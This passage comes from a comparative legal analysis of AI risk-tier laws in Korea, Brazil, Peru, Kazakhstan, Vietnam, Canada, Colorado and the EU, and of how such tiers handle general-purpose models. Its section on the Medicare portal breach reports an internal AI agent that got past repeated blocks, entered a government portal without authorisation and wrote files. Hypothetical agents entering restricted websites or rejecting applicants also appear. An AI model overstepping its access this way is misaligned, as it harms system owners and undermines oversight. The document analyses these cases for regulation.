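- A company disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation.

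If a company never writes a risk-management plan, the ministry can fine it only after discovering the violation and issuing an order that the company then disobeys. This lets companies correct honest mistakes without a fine, but it also lets them put off complying until the ministry notices.

South Korea's maximum fine is small compared with the revenue thresholds it sets for foreign companies. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide from the US International Trade Administration, a company without a Korean office may need a representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million average daily users in the country. For a company at the 1 trillion won threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of revenue. The EU AI Act's ceiling for most high-risk breaches is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide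 revenue.

The ministry has done more to implement the law than one would guess from the fines. Its enforcement decree took effect on the same day as the Act. It has published guidelines on identifying high-impact systems, companies' obligations, impact assessments, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of advanced AI. The safety guidelines cover a separate set of duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. The ministry also runs a help desk through the Korea Software Industry Association, which can answer companies' questions about their own cases.

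For at least a year, though, the ministry will generally investigate or fine companies only in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The EU postponed its own high-risk duties for longer, so it's too early to call this weak enforcement. The low fine is better evidence of weakness because it will outlast the grace period unless the Assembly changes it.

Korea's transparency rules are closer to working law than its high-impact tier is. The guidelines distinguish between AI-generated content that stays inside a service and content that people can download or share. A chatbot or game can use a logo, pop-up or notice in its interface, while exported images, audio and video need clearer labels. A company can follow these instructions without first deciding whether its product endangers fundamental rights, and a regulator can check compliance by looking at the product.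 The high-impact tier currently works more like official advice. It describes what a careful operator would do, but gives the ministry little power to act against a company that refuses to do it.

### Brazil's unfinished bill

A commission of jurists appointed by Brazil's Senate drafted a set of AI rules in 2022. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced them as Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, and the Senate approved a revised version on 10 December 2024. The bill bans uses with "excessive" risk. Like the AI Act, it includes recruitment, education, access to essential services, healthcare and the justice system among its high-risk areas.

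The high-risk duties in Brazil's bill draw less on European product-safety law. The bill has no CE mark or notified bodies. Instead, the developer or deployer of a high-risk system must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, similar to those companies know from data protection law. People affected by such a system also have the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it. The Senate's text therefore largely protects rights directly, as Almada and Radu thought most countries could. If it becomes law and is enforced, a rejected job applicant could have stronger remedies in Brazil than under the AI Act.

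Senators weakened the text before they approved it. After opposition senators and technology companies objected, the committee removed social networks' content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. It also made a preliminary risk assessment optional for most systems, whereas earlier versions had required one for every system before it went on the market. The second change may do more damage, because a company that never assesses its system is less likely to discover that the system is high-risk.

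The bill's provisions for a regulator also raise a constitutional problem. The Senate's text has the data protection authority coordinate a national system of AI regulators, in which bodies such as the central bank would supervise their own sectors. But under Brazil's constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create or reorganise federal agencies. A senator introduced this one, so a court could strike down the parts on supervision. To avoid this, President Lula's government sent Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to create the regulatory system. Congress could in theory pass the risk tiers first and the regulator later, which would leave Brazil with duties that nobody is clearly authorised to enforce.

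The Chamber of Deputies did not hold the votes planned for May 2026 and had not passed the bill by early November, after the elections. The bill will not lapse when the new Congress meets in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules protect bills that come from the Senate. The Senate will have to vote on any changes the deputies make.

Brazil's data protection authority has become stronger in the meantime. In September 2025 the government moved to turn it into a full regulatory agency with its own specialist staff, mainly to enforce a new law protecting children online. If the AI bill passes, Brazil will at least have a regulator with some experience, unlike countries that adopt the duties before building the institutions. The bill does not yet impose duties on anyone, so it shows at most that legislators can adapt the European tiers to local law, not that the adapted version works.

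### Peru and Kazakhstan

Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 is a short statute that promotes AI and sets out principles, including that security standards should depend on risk. It does not list high-risk uses. The executive added risk tiers in September 2025 through Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. Congress therefore never voted on the tiers, which are the part of Peru's law that most resembles the AI Act, and a later government could rewrite them by decree.

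The regulation prohibits some uses of AI, classifies others as high-risk, and places few requirements on the rest. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissing workers, assessing students, deciding who gets social benefits, and scoring credit. The regulation took effect in January 2026, but companies' deadlines are spread over several years by industry. The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, in the prime minister's office, supervises the rules.

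Peru's regulation copies the European categories quite faithfully but leaves out most of what would give companies a reason to comply. It has no AI-specific fines, so punishment depends on other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights. A private company that ignores the high-risk duties therefore risks little unless it also breaks another law. The European wording will probably have most effect inside the state, because the secretariat already directs how public bodies use digital technology.

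The list of bans in Kazakhstan's law is close enough to the AI Act's to suggest a European source. The law prohibits systems that manipulate people subliminally, exploit their vulnerabilities, score them on their social behaviour, or infer sensitive traits from biometric data. It also bans emotion recognition, but only without the person's consent. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work has no exception for consent, since an employee can rarely refuse an employer freely.

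Kazakhstan's law has risk levels that resemble the EU's, but it classes a system as high-risk if its failure could cause an emergency or seriously damage defence, security, the economy or essential infrastructure. Governments classify critical computer networks in a similar way. This definition suits an AI system that controls a power grid, but does little to cover one that works as designed and treats people unfairly. The tier therefore leaves out most of the EU's concern with decisions about individuals.

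President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev created Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in September 2025, before the country's AI law took effect in January 2026. The ministry is clearly responsible for the law, but its officials may be reluctant to restrict the AI industry because their main task is to expand it.

### The hiring tool under each text

A tool that scores CVs for a hospital is high-risk under the AI Act, but each country would treat it differently. It would also be high-risk in Brazil if the Senate's bill became law. The hospital or the company that made the tool would have to assess its effects, and a rejected nurse could ask for an explanation and a human review. The tool is high-risk in Peru too, but a breach of the AI rules alone would not lead to a fine.

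South Korea's statute names hiring, so the company selling the tool would probably have high-impact duties. The hospital would probably have none, because the Korean Act places duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, and an organisation that only receives such a service counts as a "user". The EU AI Act gives the hospital duties of its own.

In Vietnam the hiring tool is not on the prime minister's list, so the high-risk duties do not apply, even if no human looks at the rejected applications. It is probably not medium-risk either, because that tier concerns people who mistake AI or its output for something else. In Kazakhstan a bad hiring decision would not cause the kind of emergency that defines the high-risk level.

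The term "high-risk" has changed its meaning abroad, as Legrand and Teubner predicted, but they expected judges and officials to change it gradually through interpretation. In Vietnam and Kazakhstan, the drafters of the rules made most of the change, before any court or inspector had a case to decide. A foreign company can at least discover this kind of difference by reading both the statute and the decrees.

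## Recorded failures in Canada, Colorado and the European Union

A borrowed or home-grown AI law can also fail before anyone has to obey it. Legislators in Canada, Colorado and the European Union drew up heavy duties for high-risk or high-impact AI, but by December 2026 those duties had not yet bound any company. Canada's bill died in committee. Colorado replaced its law less than seven weeks before the start date, and the EU postponed its rules six days before they were due to apply.

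Canada borrowed part of the EU's approach, while Colorado probably developed most of its law independently. If similar problems appear in both places and in the EU itself, borrowing is unlikely to be their main cause.

### Canada: a tier without a list

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, about fourteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The bill contained two privacy statutes and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Under AIDA, companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information, or face financial penalties and criminal charges.

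The bill defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. In March 2023, an MP quoted this wording, complained that it was tautological and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

The government deliberately left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, which ministers can update more easily than a statute. Its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented the framework as the first step towards a new regulatory system. But companies could not tell whether the law would apply to them, and MPs were voting on duties without knowing who would have to perform them. One committee witness, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, said the concept was sound and potentially in line with the EU's,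 but that Parliament could not leave its definition to regulations.

In November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee a long set of amendments. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) shows the old and new wording together. A system would now be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell within a class of uses in a schedule to the act. The minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), explained the seven classes in a guide:

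- employment decisions, from recruitment to dismissal;
- decisions on whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and with what priority;
- identifying people from biometric data, except to confirm their identity with their consent, and using such data to judge behaviour or state of mind;
- moderating and ranking content on search engines and social media;
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices, which another law already covers;
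- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them;
- helping police officers to enforce the law.

Most of these classes, though not content moderation, have counterparts on the EU's list. The class on services is much wider than the European one, which covers only essential services. The cabinet could have added, changed or deleted classes without returning to Parliament, but it would have had to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be and whether another law already dealt with it. AIDA would have covered private companies' systems that the police, courts and hospitals used, but it would not have regulated government institutions.

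### Canada's rules for general-purpose systems

The amendments also added duties for general-purpose AI, which the 2022 bill had not mentioned. They defined a general-purpose system as one designed to be used, or adapted for use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some not contemplated during development.

Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause, take measures against it, and test whether those measures worked. It would also have had to build in features for human oversight, describe the system's capabilities and limitations in plain language, and make its best efforts to ensure that the public could recognise AI-generated output. An outside assessor would then have checked the company's compliance, which made the Canadian rule stricter than the EU's on this point.

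The difficulty with these duties was that a company cannot assess a use it has not foreseen. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged that developers encourage people to use such systems in "creative, unanticipated ways". The amendments therefore required whoever operated the system to keep assessing and reducing risks after release, and to report serious incidents. This is sensible, but it depends on the operator noticing new uses and the regulator hearing about them.

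A system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. If a company intended its chatbot for recruitment, for example, both sets of duties would apply. The department expected many companies to avoid this by taking measures to prevent high-impact uses. The duties for general-purpose systems applied regardless of how capable a system was, although later regulations could have distinguished between types.

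### Why AIDA died

The simplest explanation for Bill C-27's failure is bad timing. According to the Parliament of Canada's page *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the House of Commons approved the bill at second reading in April 2023 in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The industry committee then held 34 meetings on it. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and obtained a prorogation, which ends a parliamentary session and kills unfinished government bills.

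The bill had already stalled when the prorogation ended it. It was two and a half years old, and the committee had not met to discuss it for more than three months. Packaging it with a major reform of privacy law had probably slowed it down, since the committee had to work through both.

*The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) puts more weight on how the government wrote the bill. Officials developed AIDA mostly in private, with selected industry representatives. The committee later heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs, but many of these criticized choices the government had already made. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to rethink the act around human, labour and privacy rights. The Assembly of First Nations said a lawsuit was likely because the government had failed to consult First Nations during drafting. The government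 could not resolve these complaints by adding a new schedule of uses.

Attard-Frost was a critic of AIDA and may overstate how far its faults caused it to fail. But unions and rights groups opposed the bill, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Canadian technology sector criticised it too, as potentially more restrictive than the EU's AI Act. The bill therefore had few defenders outside the government.

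Supervision was another weakness. AIDA originally gave most enforcement powers to the minister, whose department also promotes the industry. The 2023 amendments moved investigations and audits to an AI and Data Commissioner, but kept the commissioner in the same department and left the power to issue orders with the minister. This was an improvement but fell short of the independent regulator critics wanted.

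Events after the prorogation help to separate bad luck from the other causes. Attard-Frost had expected the Conservatives to win the next election and regulate more lightly. The Liberals, who had introduced AIDA, won instead and could have brought it back. In June 2025 their AI minister, Evan Solomon, told The Logic (2025) that the government would not reintroduce the law wholesale. The government's June 2026 strategy contains no plan for a general AI law, and another law firm, Miller Thomson, considers AIDA unlikely to return.

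AIDA died when Parliament was prorogued, but a government that still wanted it could have revived it. It is harder to say whether its design or a change in politics kept it from returning. Solomon rejected having no rules, but he also warned against Canada stifling innovation by regulating alone. Law360 Canada places the 2026 strategy closer to the American approach than to the EU's, so a better-designed bill might also have failed.

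Ottawa has since turned to narrower bills. According to Fasken (2026), another law firm, Bill C-34 would regulate some AI chatbots together with social media, in a way similar to what AIDA envisaged. Bill C-36, introduced in June 2026, would modernise privacy law.

### How much of AIDA came from Europe

When the bill appeared in 2022, McCarthy Tétrault's *The Dawn of AI Law* called its risk-based approach "likely inspired" by the EU's. The following March, an MP read out in Parliament an analysis that noted the same resemblance but found AIDA far less prescriptive than the EU's approach, according to another openparliament.ca transcript. Neither analysis shows what the drafters had read.

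The 2023 amendments are better evidence because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said that several of them would align AIDA with the EU's AI Act. One made the duties start when a company puts a system on the market or into use. Another dealt with companies that substantially modify someone else's system, and a third required an accountability framework comparable to the EU's quality-management system. Businesses had asked for alignment because definitions that varied between countries would raise their costs.

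AIDA therefore moved closer to the European model over time. The original bill adopted the idea of a regulated tier but omitted the list of uses that defined the European tier. MPs' main complaint about clarity concerned this omission. Closer borrowing in 2022 would have avoided that fault, but it would not have supplied the missing consultation or an independent regulator.

Kahn-Freund expected countries to change the parts of a law that distribute power, which fits the Canadian case better. Canada's government exempted itself and gave a minister powers that the EU leaves to market surveillance authorities. Both choices reflected political convenience in Canada more than the European text.

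### Colorado: from prevention to notice

Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. Holland & Knight (2026) call it the first American law to impose broad obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. The act mainly required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system contributes to unlawful differences in treatment or outcomes between groups.

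Colorado legislators had been working to revise the act since it was signed, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They first moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, then challenged the act in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, Scace (2026) writes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

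According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and both chambers had passed it by 9 May. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped; other discrimination law still applies |
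| Risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Deployers, at least yearly | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, unless obvious | Dropped |
| Documentation for deployers | Developers | Kept, with less about testing for bias |
| Notice that a system will influence a decision | Deployers | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
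| Explanation of an adverse decision | Deployers | Kept; due within 30 days |
| Correcting inaccurate personal data | Deployers | Kept |
| Human review of an adverse decision | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the problem |

Nearly all the duties that Colorado dropped would have required companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. The remaining duties mostly require companies to warn people that a decision is coming or help them after it is made. A rejected applicant will learn that software ranked the applications, but nobody will have had to check beforehand whether it ranked women lower. Applicants will therefore have to discover any pattern themselves, although they see only their own results.

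### What Colorado kept

Colorado abandoned the phrase "high-risk" but still regulates by use. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that influences decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It drops legal services, which the 2024 act included. The repeal is therefore evidence of opposition to heavy preventive duties, but little evidence against classifying systems by use.

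It is also harder to avoid the new act than Vietnam's list by adding a token human. An output "materially influences" a decision if it affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor. The definition expressly includes ranking and scoring, so the act covers the CV-screening tool even though a recruiter makes the final choice. Anyone who reviews an adverse decision must be trained, have the power to overturn it, consider the underlying evidence, and not default to the system's output. The hospital that bought the tool has these duties too, because the act's exemption for health-care organisations does not cover employment decisions.

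A separate exclusion covers general chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, provided an acceptable-use policy prohibits such use. The chatbot's maker can meet most of these conditions through its sales material and terms of service. A recruiter who uses the chatbot to rank CVs anyway intends it for a consequential decision, which arguably removes the exclusion. Even then, the maker would generally have no documentation duties for a use it never offered.

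The new act may put more pressure on companies in one respect. When a decision violates Colorado's discrimination law, a court must hold the developer and the deployer each responsible for their share of the fault. Contract terms are void if they shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts to the other party. A software vendor that can't pass this liability to its customers has a reason to test for bias even without a legal duty to test. But someone must first discover the discrimination and sue under existing law, because the act creates no new right to sue.

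Public enforcement will start small. For the first year the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The same department must write rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. Companies have little reason to expect frequent inspections on this budget, although enforcement may not be weak, because the department has other staff and can set its own priorities.

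### Why Colorado changed its mind

Business opposition best explains what the replacement contains. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that companies criticised the 2024 act for its broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, which the replacement dropped. Efforts to revise the act began long before the court's order, so xAI's lawsuit cannot have been the original cause.

The lawsuit probably helps explain why legislators acted so quickly. They had failed for two years to agree on a replacement, then passed one within two weeks of the restraining order, as the old act's start date approached. The federal government added pressure. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, notes that a Trump administration executive order challenged state AI laws. The executive order's effect is hard to measure separately, since legislators had other reasons to act.

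The quick replacement did not end xAI's court challenge, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns could delay the new act as well. Colorado also did not learn whether the old duties worked. Companies predicted high costs and supporters predicted less discrimination, but the state repealed the duties before either side had data from experience.

### Transplant or parallel development

Colorado's drafters could easily have read the European text. The European Parliament approved the final AI Act in March 2024, two months before Polis signed SB 24-205. Both laws use the terms "high-risk" and "deployer", require risk management, and list many of the same sensitive uses.

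However, the act used American legal mechanisms. It relied on reasonable care, a familiar standard in American negligence law, and on enforcement by the state attorney general under consumer-protection law. It had no banned practices, notified bodies, harmonised standards or CE mark. It mainly addressed discrimination, whereas the EU's high-risk duties also cover safety and other rights. American legislators also had their own models. The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which never passed, would have required companies to assess automated systems that make critical decisions about people, and a Connecticut bill had already set out much of the Colorado act's structure.

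SB 24-205 therefore more likely developed in parallel with the European law, with some shared vocabulary. It does not meet the test for a borrowed law, because nobody has shown that its drafters acknowledged a European source, and its wording is not close enough to imply one. The drafters might still have taken confidence from Europe's example, but direct evidence of that would have to come from their correspondence or interviews with them.

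If this is right, Colorado's experience weakens the argument that Canada's AIDA failed because it used a foreign model. Colorado's legislature wrote its law in familiar legal terms, for institutions that already existed, and still could not bring the law's main duties into force.

### The EU misses its own deadlines

Under the EU's AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the harmonised standards for high-risk AI by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

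Member states were also late in creating national authorities. The European Union admits in the recitals to its 2026 amendments that this delay, along with delays in arrangements for conformity assessment, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It concluded that it could not justify the added costs of starting on time.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules until standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the Council made the fixed dates binding instead. This gave companies certainty, but the rules will start on those dates even if the standards are late again, unless legislators intervene a second time.

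Official pages give different adoption dates for the amending regulation because they refer to different steps. The Council of the EU's text records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation itself is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for listed systems.

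| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems on the Annex III list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

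The delay is longer in practice than the sixteen months in the table. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the duties start may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A firm could launch a CV-screening tool for private employers in November 2027 and go on selling it for years. Frequent updates will limit this advantage, but regulators and companies will have to argue over which updates significantly change the design.

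Some of the promised help will also arrive late in the new timetable. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI requirements with product law, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring products after sale. Providers of listed systems will then have three months to apply the monitoring guidance. Assessors already approved under product-safety laws may, under certain conditions, check high-risk AI from July 2026 until January 2028. That permission ends about six months before the product rules begin, so the assessors will need a separate designation under the AI Act to continue.

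### Late standards or political retreat

The official explanation for the delay is that the institutions were not ready, and the timetable supports it. The EU postponed the parts that depend most on harmonised standards and notified bodies. The law firm Steptoe notes that the EU did not suspend the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models. Those rules can operate without either.

A second explanation is pressure from Washington and from European companies and politicians. The same regulation made changes that the delay in standards alone would not have required, such as softening the AI literacy duty. But it also added a ban, so not all of its changes were concessions to industry.

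The two explanations are compatible. The lack of standards made a delay reasonable, and political pressure probably made legislators more willing to choose one. The AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when standards are missing, but the recitals list these specifications, along with alternative guidance, among the things that came late. A government determined to keep the August 2026 date could have put more effort into that fallback.

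The Act's product-safety method may also have caused some of the delay, because standards bodies have far more experience with electrical faults than with discrimination. The recitals do not include this explanation, and it is hard to tell from a late standard whether the subject was too difficult or the drafters had too little time.

### When the donor postpones

Because of the delay, the supporting documents for the law these countries borrowed do not yet exist. A small country might reasonably have planned to accept European harmonised standards instead of writing its own. Vietnam's duties for high-risk systems take effect before the EU's, so its companies will probably have to show compliance without those standards.

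The 2026 amendments also changed the text that recipients had borrowed. Norway can receive such amendments through the EEA. A country that borrowed voluntarily has to notice them and decide whether to legislate again. Unless it updates its law, its version will drift from the original. This weakens the argument that similar laws save companies money, although the older rule may suit the country better.

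So far there is little sign that countries borrowing from the EU's law stopped because of Europe's hesitation. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law three weeks after the Commission proposed the delay, and South Korea's law took effect the following month as planned. Both governments may have been too far along to reconsider, or may have cared more about their own industrial and diplomatic aims than about Europe's timetable. Brazil's stalled bill could be a better test because its legislators can still change the dates.

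The postponement also complicates the prediction that recipients will copy tiers without the institutions behind them. The EU itself would have lacked many of those institutions on 2 August 2026. If a recipient lacks them when its law's duties begin, the cause may be borrowing or, equally, that the institutions take longer to build than any legislature has allowed. A fairer comparison would measure how long each jurisdiction takes to establish them after passing its law.

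### Virginia and the danger of counting failures

Virginia's legislature passed a bill in early 2025 that, like Colorado's first act, would have imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI used in consequential decisions. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March 2025, arguing that it would burden businesses, especially smaller ones, and that existing laws already protected consumers.

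Youngkin's objections to this bill are hard to separate from ordinary party conflict, because he was a Republican and Democrats controlled the legislature. His veto still looks like a clearer rejection of the bill's content than a missed deadline or a court order would have been. It adds to the evidence that heavy duties attract opposition. Because the bill's closest model was American, though, the veto is almost no evidence on whether European rules work poorly when other jurisdictions borrow them.

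Four troubled laws are too few to support a general rule, especially since they appear here because they ran into trouble. Vietnam, South Korea, Peru and Kazakhstan brought laws with risk tiers into force over the same period. Someone who looked only at those four countries could conclude that such laws are easy to adopt.

The laws that took effect generally require less of private companies. South Korea's fines are tiny, Peru has no AI-specific fine, and Vietnam's list omits hiring. Canada, Colorado, Virginia and the EU tried to impose stricter duties, which companies, courts or opposition parties could resist. Strictness may therefore predict failure better than foreign origin does. This is a guess from eight cases that differ in many other ways, and a law that took effect may still change little.

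Better evidence will require records of how the duties work in practice. Colorado will start producing some in January 2028, when its attorney general must begin reporting how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how often it has let companies correct a violation first. The requirement expires at the start of 2030, so it guarantees only two annual reports.

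## Whether use-based tiers can classify a general-purpose model

Before a risk-tier law can impose heavy duties on an AI system, someone has to say what the system is for. Unlike the maker of a CV-screening tool, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this in a sentence. This difficulty would remain even if every delayed law had started on time and every regulator had enough staff.

### Why a tier needs a use

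Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, observe that one must choose an event before measuring the probability in the Act's definition of risk. For the CV tool, the event might be that a qualified nurse is left out of the top twenty because of her age. A tester can run old applications through the tool and count how often this happens. Nobody can write a complete list of such events for a general-purpose model, because each new use adds its own.

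A system's purpose also affects how much danger the law tolerates. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act's classification as a balance between the harm a system could do to people's rights and its legitimate purpose. One of their examples is emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally bans but allows for medical or safety reasons. The software may be identical in both cases. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so there is nothing definite to weigh against the harm.

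Some dangers barely depend on what a model is used for. A model that can find exploitable flaws in software can do so whether a bank is testing its own defences or a thief is attacking the bank. The developer has the most influence over how strong that ability is and which requests the model will answer. Yet a use-based tier places no duties on the developer unless the developer offers the model for a regulated use.

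A use-based tier works if someone can identify the use in advance and the danger comes mainly from that use, but not if the danger comes mainly from the model's capabilities, regardless of who uses it or why.

### One model in four situations

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it through a chatbot, which it describes as an assistant for everyday work. The same model then appears in four situations:

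- **Hiring.** A hospital recruiter pastes two hundred CVs into the chatbot and asks for the twenty best applicants.
- **Cyberattack.** A criminal asks the chatbot for help breaking into a company's network.
- **Agent.** A market-research firm uses the model as an agent, a program that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as opening websites and running code. The firm tells it to collect published prices, but it also enters a restricted part of a competitor's website.
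- **Internal use.** Before releasing the model, the developer runs it only for its own researchers, who use it to write code.

The hiring case is the hardest to classify in the EU. Kaminski and Selbst read the Act as leaving a general-purpose chatbot outside the tiers, but the hospital's use could make it high-risk. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Kaminski and Selbst expect this to happen mainly through fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task. But Article 25 refers to the system's purpose, and a recruiter can arguably change what a chatbot is for without altering the model. If a regulator agreed, the hospital would have all of a provider's duties. Otherwise the chatbot would stay outside the high-risk tier, and the hospital would not have even the lighter duties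 of a deployer.

If a hospital uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants in South Korea, probably nobody owes the high-impact duties, because the hospital is only a "user" and the chatbot's maker never offered it for hiring. Vietnam's high-risk list doesn't include hiring. The chatbot may be medium-risk there because people could mistake its output for a person's work, but that tier doesn't require anyone to check how it ranks applicants.

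Vietnam's law does more in the other cases, because its incident duties do not depend on a tier. In VGP's translation, a serious incident is any event during an AI system's operation that causes or risks significant harm to people, property or cybersecurity, among other things. Developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help fix it.

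| Case | European Union | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | High-risk duties fall on the hospital if it has changed the chatbot's purpose; otherwise on nobody | Probably no high-impact duties for anyone | No high-risk duties; maker and hospital may have to answer to officials |
| Cyberattack | No tier applies; criminal law binds the attacker | No tier applies; criminal law binds the attacker | Article 7 prohibits the misuse; the maker must respond to a serious incident |
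| Agent | No high-risk duties, because collecting prices is not a listed use | No high-impact duties, because collecting prices is not a named area | Developer, provider, deployer and user share the duties on serious incidents |
| Internal use | No high-risk duties, because writing code is not a listed use | Probably no high-impact duties | The developer has duties if a serious incident occurs |

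The table leaves out disclosure rules for chatbots and the separate duties that the EU and South Korea attach to the most capable models. It also makes Vietnam's law look stronger than it may be in practice, because the reporting portal is delayed and the law itself sets no fines.

### The Medicare portal breach

A real incident in 2026 combined the last two cases. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), on 18 June OpenAI's research team set an internal model to research public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

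The breach caused little known harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual, although investigations were continuing. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to patient records.

The breach shows what a risk-tier law would have to cover, though it is not an example of one failing, because Australia has none. Research on public spending is not a regulated use in the EU, South Korea or Vietnam. The danger came from how the agent carried out the task, and nobody had intended it to enter the portal without permission.

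Albanese said lessons from the incident would inform Australia's planned legislation on AI standards. If Parliament copied the EU's tiers, Australia would gain rules on hiring and credit scoring, but those tiers would not cover the agent involved in the incident.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in Parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address for security tip-offs from the public. A reporting deadline could have shortened the four weeks between those dates, but it could have done less about the nearly eight weeks before 12 August, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers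 to monitor their agents while they run.

### Harm that no provider intends

Adding cyberattacks to the high-risk list would achieve little, because a system's tier depends on the purpose for which its provider offers it, and no respectable company offers a chatbot for breaking into networks. Even a much longer list would mostly cover uses that companies are willing to advertise.

The AI Act's duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to systems already classified as high-risk, so it does not fill this gap. Under the tiers alone, the maker of a chatbot that can write attack code has no such duty.

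The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material shows that legislators can regulate what a system is able to do. A similar rule for cyberattacks would be harder to draft. Child sexual abuse material has no legitimate use, but security staff need much of the same help as attackers, so a ban on models that can find software flaws would also take a useful tool from the people who fix those flaws.

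An agent may also take up a listed use without anyone choosing it. Suppose a hospital manager tells an agent to clear a crowded inbox, and it scores the job applications there and sends out rejections. Hiring is a listed use in the EU, but the developer did not offer the agent for recruitment and the manager did not ask it to assess anyone. It is unclear whose intended purpose would make the system high-risk, and a regulator would decide only after the applicants had been rejected.

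### Deployers who cannot change the model

If a regulator treats the hospital in the hiring case as a provider, the hospital must document how the system works, show that its training data were suitable for selecting nurses, and make the system appropriately accurate. But the hospital did not choose the training data and cannot inspect them or correct the model. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version at any time.

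Article 25 requires the original provider to supply information and technical access, but the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a statement in the chatbot's terms of service could leave the hospital with a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs. As Kaminski and Selbst explain, model developers must also give documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. This helps a software firm that makes a hiring tool more than a hospital that uses a chatbot.

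National regulators may be in a stronger position than the hospital. Kaminski and Selbst describe what an authority must do if it suspects that a general-purpose system breaks the Act's requirements when deployers use it unmodified. The authority must work with the AI Office, and can ask the Office to obtain information that the developer refuses to provide. Legislators therefore foresaw something like the hiring case, but left its classification uncertain.

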